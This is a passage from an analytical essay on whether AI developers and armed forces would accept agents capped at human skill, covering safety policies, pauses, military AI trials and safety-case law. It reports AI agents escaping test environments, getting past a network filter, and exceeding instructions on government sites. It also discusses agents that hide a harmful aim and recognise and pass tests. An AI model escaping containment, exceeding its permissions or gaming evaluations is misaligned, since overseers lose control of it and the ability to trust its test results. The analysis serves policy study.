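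OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. A criminal who can already get instructions from one model gains little from getting them from a second. Fortune (2025) reports that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it only limits how far safeguards can fall. Suppose three developers' safeguards scored 10, 10 and 3, and the first two had rules like OpenAI's. Both could go down to 4, provided they judged that the overall risk would hardly change. If the third developer then dropped to 1, they could go down to 2, so the least careful developer would determine how low the other two could go.

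OpenAI would have to announce any use of the exception. When one of its own models approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and it has not mentioned the exception in its public accounts of that decision.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical page on an anonymous website, describes the change. Anthropic had promised to pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to contain them. Under version 3.0, it pauses only if its leaders decide both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the danger is "material". Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

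A commenter on the forum LessWrong puts numbers on this argument (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a developer believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The argument depends on the developer actually being more careful than its rival. If two rivals each believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong, and neither stops.

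Either exception would end a cap on ability. A developer with capped agents and a rule like OpenAI's could argue for lifting the cap as soon as a rival sold an uncapped agent, which is when the developer would start losing customers because of the cap. Anthropic's front-runner condition would fail at about the same time, because a developer with capped agents loses its lead once rivals' agents become more capable than its demonstrators.

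### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer.

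On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model specifically because of cyber risks.

OpenAI also accepted the continuing expense of monitoring what its models do during much of their training and testing. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, so a developer that spends $100 million on running them would spend about $20 million more on monitoring. This is one of the few published figures for a safety tax. A cap could add far more computing in AI research, where an agent held to the level of Jaffe and Sherburn's experts would need 130% more computing for its experiments than the best uncapped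 model.

The slowdown was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did have Critical ability but that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Astra came out two days later. That weekend, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

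OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

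A more recent escape was also a reason for the decision. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one, so it lost the work as well as the time. The pause covered training, evaluation and internal use of the models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running, so the company could keep earning money from its existing models.

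Both pauses followed incidents. OpenAI had concrete evidence that its safeguards had failed, and outsiders were watching. The case for capping agents' ability rests partly on harms that have never happened, and a developer would have to accept the cap without such an incident.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic says it slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial in a race" in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei added that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

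Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving model capabilities to working on safety and security. It continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. These details come from a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

Anthropic's second step was the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei says even a short wait gives researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. He wants the law to require everyone to wait more than four times as long. He is evidently willing to accept a longer delay if his rivals must do the same, as the race models would predict.

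Anthropic was also well placed to afford a delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters in a row while it was calling for everyone to slow down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market on 19 November, the largest such sale on record. The airlines Rose studied likewise had fewer accidents after profitable years. A developer short of money and behind its rivals might have chosen differently. As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to answer to investors every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met analysts' forecasts.

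The LessWrong commenter thinks OpenAI lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn as Anthropic gave up. If so, the delay barely changed the two companies' relative positions. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing how Anthropic had planned to use its computers.

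Amodei gives another reason for restraint, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies become much more interested in those practices, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If this is right, competition for staff rewards some safety practices even when competition for customers doesn't.

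Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but has doubts. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice the company seems proudest of, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value. The strategy also works best for a leading company, and Anthropic gives others a reason to go faster by staying in front. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

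### Removing one dangerous skill

Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, rather than time, to limit misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, about doubling its failure rate. The model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which got 33%.

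This is the closest any of the developers came in these two years to selling a deliberately weakened product, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison.

Moonshot had reasons to choose this safeguard. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor their use or withdraw them, so what it leaves out of training matters more than it does for a closed model. The company was also attracting political attention. Quartz (2026) reports that the release of an earlier model, Kimi K3, had helped set off a US dispute that July over whether to restrict open-weight models.

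Most customers lose nothing when a model is worse at hacking, and those who want that skill can train the model further themselves. A general cap would affect work that customers do pay for, such as speeding up the software firm's payments program.

### Models that staff would not release

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

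The report relies on people inside the companies, but some employees have also spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the company and OpenAI were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Curi and colleagues quote Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

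Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would help a firm that sells capped agents in the short term, because its customers could not buy the strongest rival. The benefit would not last if the developer used the internal model to design better products. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What outsiders can see

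The public hears about restraint more often than about cuts to safety work. A developer that delays a model can win praise, recruits and lawmakers' sympathy by announcing the delay, but it gains nothing by announcing that it tested a model for three days instead of three weeks. Suppose developers make ten decisions to be more careful and publicise eight of them, and make ten decisions to be less careful, two of which leak. An observer would see four times as many decisions to be more careful as decisions to be less careful, although the true numbers are equal.

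Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's published rules, but it is harder to find out how strictly the company applies them or how many people it employs to do so. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about one such team. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

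Some incidents also become public only when outsiders report them. In September the evaluation group Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. Condon notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Some restraint stays hidden too, as when a company quietly decides not to release a model. But developers have an incentive to publicise good behaviour, so the announced pauses and delays probably make them look more careful than they are. Better evidence may come from outsiders who work inside the companies. On 16 November OpenAI began letting Transluce and three other organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within, under the rules in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have about the same access as employees.

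### No ceiling at human level

None of these developers has accepted a general limit at the level of human ability. Moonshot's filter applies to one skill. OpenAI and Anthropic resume work when they judge their safeguards good enough, and then train a more capable model. The limits Altman proposes for the whole industry would rise over time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that he believes it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

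The cost of a delay differs greatly from the cost of a ceiling. A standard formula that fits the odds in Li Gan's model of three competing labs gives these chances for a lab that falls behind two level rivals:

| How far behind | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|
| Level | 33% |
| Six weeks | 31% |
| One year | 17% |
| Three years | 3% |

By this measure, Anthropic would lose about two percentage points from its delay, or less if its smaller projects make up some of the time. A lab that kept its agents at the human level would move down the table each year once its rivals had passed that level.

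## What armed forces accept

Armies have more reason than developers to want the strongest agent available, because an army that holds its agents at the human level risks losing battles, while a developer risks losing customers. Armies also have more reason to fear such an agent, since it may control weapons. No company has offered an armed force a strictly capped agent, so the evidence comes from the agents and weapons that forces have tested, bought or restricted.

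### The AlphaDogfight trials

On 20 August 2020, an AI agent called Falco fought an American F-16 pilot five times in a simulator and won every time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the contest as the final event of its AlphaDogfight Trials. The pilot, identified only by the call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. If the two had been evenly matched, Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights.

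Heron Systems, a small company, trained Falco with reinforcement learning. Over about five weeks, Falco fought billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other AI agents that had different rewards and ways of flying. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it learned to turn hard at the start, fly straight at its opponent while firing, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

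American pilots don't practise this attack. Their training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. In the simulator, both aircraft routinely broke these limits. The rules prevent collisions in training and wouldn't apply in a war, but Banger said that following them builds habits. He said he might not be comfortable steering to where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit that.

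Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a weapons instructor 5–0. In Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, its developers describe three policies, rewarded respectively for gaining a controlling position, for cautious gun attacks and for aggressive ones. A fourth policy switched among them as the fight changed. This agent took shots from head-on and from the side, so two separate teams had arrived at similar tactics. The simulator's scoring helps explain why. An aircraft that held its opponent in its sights at a distance of d feet, between 500 and 3,000, did damage each second of:

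(3,000 − d) / 2,500

It therefore did twice as much damage at 500 feet as at 1,750, and the most rewarding distance was the closest the training rules allow.

An agent that had learned from Banger would also have learned his habits. Cohen and Hutter's corollary suggests that a very pessimistic agent would almost certainly never make a head-on attack if its demonstrator never did. An air force could recover some of the loss by having its pilots ignore the training rules in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, but the pilots would still lack Falco's aim, which the event's commentators called superhuman. That aim did not come simply from faster reactions, so speeding up a copy of a human pilot might not have been enough to match it. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to do so 50 times a second. Its lead developer credits smoother control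 with keeping opponents inside the one-degree cone that stood in for a gun.

The score probably overstates the advantage Falco would have in a real war. Falco was given the exact positions and movements of both aircraft, and each fight was between two aircraft using only guns.

Banger saw uses for both kinds of agent. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot in combat. He also imagined a wingman that had learned his assumptions so well that it could predict with 98–99% probability what he would do. A capped agent that had learned from him could be that wingman, but it probably wouldn't take the head-on shot.

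### From the simulator to the air

In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew the first dogfights between human pilots and an AI in a real jet, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from billions of simulated fights instead of from records of pilots' engagements. The results against human pilots in the air are classified.

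The early simulations contained no rule against overloading the airframe, so the developers added one before the live flights. The aircraft also carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, even though the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The Air Force made an uncapped agent safer by forbidding specific actions and keeping a person on board. These precautions reduce the agent's ability much less than capping it at the pilot's level would.

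Later tests have removed some of the conditions that favoured Falco. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, while a pilot aboard could take back control with a switch. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA was preparing for combat at longer range (Aviation Week, *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*).

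In June 2025 Sweden tested an agent called Centaur, which flew a Gripen E fighter in long-range mock combat against a crewed Gripen D and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire (TWZ, *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*). In November 2026 the Gripen's maker, Saab, said it had flown agents of its own. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that these agents had spent millions of hours in simulators, where Saab judged their actions against set objectives.

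All of these were tests, and DARPA says "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in real war. But the developers that have described their training methods let their agents improve by trial and error in simulation. Copying good pilots would have been an obvious alternative if air forces had thought matching them was enough.

### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

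Ukraine's forces, by contrast, have adopted autonomy because the enemy can jam the radio signals that pilots have needed to steer most small attack drones. Drones account for about 95% of battlefield strikes, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

Autonomous navigation lets a drone finish its attack without a radio signal. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The share rises because the drones no longer need a stable radio link or constant manual control, which also makes the operator's skill less important. The drones are not very precise, but Ukrainian forces accept this when they only need to hit within a reasonable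 distance of a point.

An invented example shows how much of such a gain a capped agent could provide. Suppose the radio link survives on one flight in four. When it does, a good operator hits the target 60% of the time. An autonomous drone doesn't need the link.

| Who steers the drone | Share of drones that hit | Drones needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator by radio | 15% | 667 |
| Capped agent with the operator's skill | 60% | 167 |
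| Uncapped agent that hits 90% of the time | 90% | 111 |

Replacing the radio link with an agent that matches the operator's skill saves 500 drones for every 100 hits, and an agent that exceeds it saves only 56 more.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. In *‘We don’t have infantry’*, Livingstone (2026) reports that machines increasingly hold its front line. An agent with average human skill is very useful when the alternative is an empty trench or a drone with nobody to fly it.

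The strict designs have a particular weakness here because they rely on asking a demonstrator for help, which a jammed drone can't do. It would have to break off the attack or continue without the protection that asking provides. If the agent in the example needed help on a tenth of its flights and broke off each time, its hit rate would fall from 60% to 54%. Cohen and Hutter prove that requests eventually die out, but that may not happen during a war in which the enemy keeps changing its tactics. CSIS notes that target-recognition software already needs constant updates for this reason. It also says the software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, which an agent that copied its operators' judgements might not do.

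Drones with this kind of autonomy were rare until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March 2025 that about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance, and cited an estimate that the military wanted to raise that share to at least half that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) still described both sides' systems as limited and suited to specific tasks, such as steering the last part of an attack. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator.

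### Governments want speed and few restrictions

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. It sets no limit on an agent's skill, so a weapon with an uncapped agent can comply.

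The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) puts much more weight on speed. It directs the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid use, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but the board might be able to waive parts of it because the directive is department policy, not statute.

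Two of the strategy's buying rules are relevant to capped agents. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, which is a "primary procurement criterion". A supplier could release a new version of a capped agent every month and meet the deadline, but it would not be providing the "latest and greatest" models that the strategy calls for. Contracts must also allow "any lawful use". A capped agent could meet this rule, because its maker could license it for any purpose, but the rule shows how little patience the department has for limits that suppliers impose. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, similarly argues that the advantage of acting quickly is leading defence planners to put less emphasis on agreement with other countries' norms.

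The department's dispute with Anthropic tested that patience. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. It called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and it did not reject fully autonomous ones in principle. It argued that today's best AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them, and said the department had turned down an offer to work together on reliability. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei on the models' "basic unpredictability".

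In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the judge left the military free to choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms.

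In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

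This dispute is about what the military may do with a model, not how able the model is, but the court's concern also applies to the pessimistic agent, which sometimes stops and hands over to its demonstrator. In an office, that would delay work by a few minutes, but during an air raid it could make the operation fail. Anthropic's objection counts in the agent's favor. If unpredictability is what makes current models unfit for weapons, an agent that behaves as a known operator would has a real advantage. Both sides say they want reliability, but the Pentagon fears that an agent will stop when it is needed, and Anthropic fears that it will take actions it shouldn't.

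China's public position gives American planners little reason to expect restraint. In 2018 its diplomats told a United Nations meeting that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and they defined the weapons so narrowly that few would qualify. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to remain under human control. These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would buy, and an agent that outperforms every human pilot could still be under human control.

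### Where forces have paid for control

Armed forces have sometimes accepted less readiness in return for more control. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code from higher authority. A lock reduces the risk of unauthorised use but adds a risk that the weapon will fail when the president orders a strike. The US Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submarine might be unable to receive a code. A drone that needs to consult its demonstrator would have the same problem if its communications were jammed.

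The locks are encouraging for supporters of a cap because a government paid for protection against a catastrophe that had never happened. But a lock doesn't make a bomb less powerful, whereas a cap leaves an agent less able than its rival. The order also came from a civilian leader who could bind every American unit in Europe at once, so no commander had to give up readiness alone.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The Army kept the Patriot, which has to engage missiles that arrive too fast for unaided people to handle. It added human oversight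 and improved its procedures rather than settle for a weapon that could do only what its operators could.

Air forces refused for much longer to rely on machine learning. Pope and colleagues note that autopilots and ground-avoidance systems still use fixed rules because users don't trust AI enough to replace them. Kohler says the high risk kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems until the X-62A. Air forces therefore used the more predictable technology for years while a more capable one was under development. DARPA set out to end this by testing uncapped agents to build trust in them, rather than by limiting agents to their pilots' ability.

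The people who would work beside these agents have some influence over which ones armed forces accept. General Mark Kelly, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist autonomous aircraft they did not completely trust. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who surveyed American officers, found that many supported adopting AI-enabled weapons they did not fully trust, and that they trusted such weapons more under human oversight. This caution could favor capped agents, although an uncapped agent with a good test record and an off switch might satisfy the same officers.

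### Which tasks suit a capped agent

The value of extra ability depends on whether an enemy is trying to do the same task better.

| Task | What decides the result | Is the level of a good operator enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Close air combat, missile defence | Small advantages in aim and timing | Rarely, once the enemy has something better |
| Strike drones under jamming | Finishing the attack without a radio link, and having enough drones | Often |
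| Flying beside a crewed fighter | Skill, and whether the pilot can predict the agent | Perhaps |
| Supply, maintenance and routine paperwork | Accuracy, security and volume | Usually |
| Planning a campaign against an opponent | The better plan | Only while the enemy's planning is no better |

In contests of aim and timing, a small disadvantage leads to serious losses. An air force whose agents win 40% of their duels loses three aircraft for every two it shoots down. The same reasoning applies as in the race models, but the consequences of losing are worse, and a commander who expected to face agents like Falco would be unlikely to accept a cap.

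Logistics and staff work involve far more people than combat does, and far fewer direct contests with an opponent. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million personnel access to AI models, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An agent that ordered spare parts as well as the best supply officer, at every base and at any hour, would be much better than what most units have. But as in civilian offices, uncapped models can also do this work, and the department is already paying for them.

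Some staff work is not routine, though. The January strategy includes a project to develop agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Armed forces would welcome an agent that plans as well as the best general, but only until the enemy had a better one.

Flying large numbers of drones is probably the best military use for agents capped at their demonstrators' ability. The US Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed aircraft to fly with its fighters over the next decade, and Ukraine needs far more drones than it can find skilled pilots for. A good pilot that can be copied would be useful to both forces even if it never improved. A human leader may also find it easier to work with an aircraft that flies as a colleague would. These advantages would shrink if enemy drones began to hunt the aircraft, because the better agent would usually win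 each fight.

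## Whether safety-case requirements change the choice

A law could require every developer to make a safety case, an argument that its agent is safe enough, before anyone uses the agent. Such a law might favour capped agents if their safety were easier to prove, even though it would set no limit on ability and need not mention demonstrators. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades.

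### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an agent maintaining a bank's payments program will almost never cause a loss of more than $10 million. It divides this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and supports each with evidence such as test results, proofs and operating records. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, a case covers a system only "within a particular training or deployment context", so the bank's case wouldn't cover a hospital that used the same agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and regulators could use them to check that the system meets their requirements. Setting out the argument step by step also makes its weak points easier to find.

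*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

Nobody has written a safety case for a strictly capped agent, but one for the bank might look like the middle column of this table.

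| Step | Capped agent | Uncapped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why its normal behaviour is safe | The engineer it learned from works safely | It behaved safely in tests |
| Why it won't do something new and harmful | It does only what the engineer might do, and asks when unsure | Tests predict what it will do in situations nobody has met |
| What happens if it goes wrong | The engineer can take over, and could have made most of the same changes | Monitors must recognise harm in methods that no engineer would use |

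The engineer's record is weaker evidence than it looks. If the engineer has made 10,000 changes to the program without a serious loss, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious losses is below about 3 in 10,000 changes. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a thousand copies of the agent, each making 500 changes a year, would cause about 50 serious losses a year. The developer could strengthen the case by pooling the records of many engineers, or by having a second person check the riskiest changes, as many banks already do.

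Once the uncapped agent starts to use methods of its own, its developer has no human record to rely on and has to depend on tests and monitoring. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a harmful aim it would hide. To reduce that to 1%, they need evidence that is 11 times as likely if the agent is safe as if it isn't. If an agent with a hidden aim would recognise a test and pass it 90% of the time, while a safe one always passes, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely from a safe agent. The agent would have to pass 23 independent tests to provide enough evidence, and these tests wouldn't be independent, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the next.

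### The weak step in the capped agent's case

The claim that the agent does only what its engineer might do rests on Cohen and Hutter's theorems. These assume that one of the agent's models is true, and they describe a calculation that nobody can carry out at a useful scale. The bank would therefore be buying an approximation, and the developer would have to show that it behaves like the ideal agent wherever a mistake could be serious.

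Suppose the developer approximates the design with 20 trained models and has the agent ask for help when their predictions differ. The bank then joins a new payments network on which cancelled transfers can't be recovered. If none of the 20 models accounts for this, they all predict that cancelling a batch is harmless, and the agent cancels it without asking. The ideal agent would have kept a more pessimistic model in its set.

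The developer could create unfamiliar hazards and count how often the agent asks for help. If it asked every time in 300 trials, the developer could be 95% confident that it would ask at least 99% of the time, but only for hazards like those the testers had thought of. The capped agent's safety case therefore depends on whether tests predict behaviour in untested situations, as the uncapped agent's does. The capped agent's developer has less to prove, because they only need to show that the agent asks when it should. An imitator's mistakes are also more likely to be clumsy than skilful, whereas an agent trained for results may pursue a mistaken aim very effectively.

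Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The strict designs partly address the theoretical part of this objection. But for a product that a bank could buy next year, Westover is probably right about both kinds of agent.

### What the law requires in late 2026

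No major AI law or agreement requires a full safety case that a regulator must accept before release. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

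A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. They must also normally involve outside evaluators. These requirements have much of the structure of a safety case, but each developer writes its own standard of acceptable risk and doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model after release and fine its developer.

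California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't need the state's permission to release it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

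New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and require faster incident reporting. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have helped agents limited to their demonstrators' ability, but the final version dropped it.

These American laws rely heavily on frameworks that the companies write themselves. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* finds that such frameworks fall short of even the basic risk management of a mature industry. It credits an earlier version of Anthropic's policy with borrowing from the safety case, because the company had to argue affirmatively that its model was still well below a dangerous level of ability. A capped agent wouldn't necessarily pass that test, because an agent only as able as an expert biologist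 could still help a beginner make a weapon.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by the heads of six AI and chip companies, adds no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
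- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The third layer resembles a safety-case review, but the auditor assesses the company's controls and doesn't have to decide whether a particular agent is safe enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race at all.

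The federal government also reviews some models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that participation was optional and that only selected companies would see the details. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that in practice this is a licensing system without authority from Congress, because the president decides what standards a model must meet and when its developer may release it. If so, the US government can already refuse a release. But a developer couldn't tell from published rules whether capping its agent would count in its favour.

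### Military and internal use

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. An air force choosing between a capped and an uncapped pilot would therefore get little guidance from either law.

The rules on internal use differ more. The EU's Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, along with models used only for a company's internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law requires a developer to prove that an internal agent is safe before using it to design the next one. The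 White House accord covers training as well as deployment, but it is voluntary.

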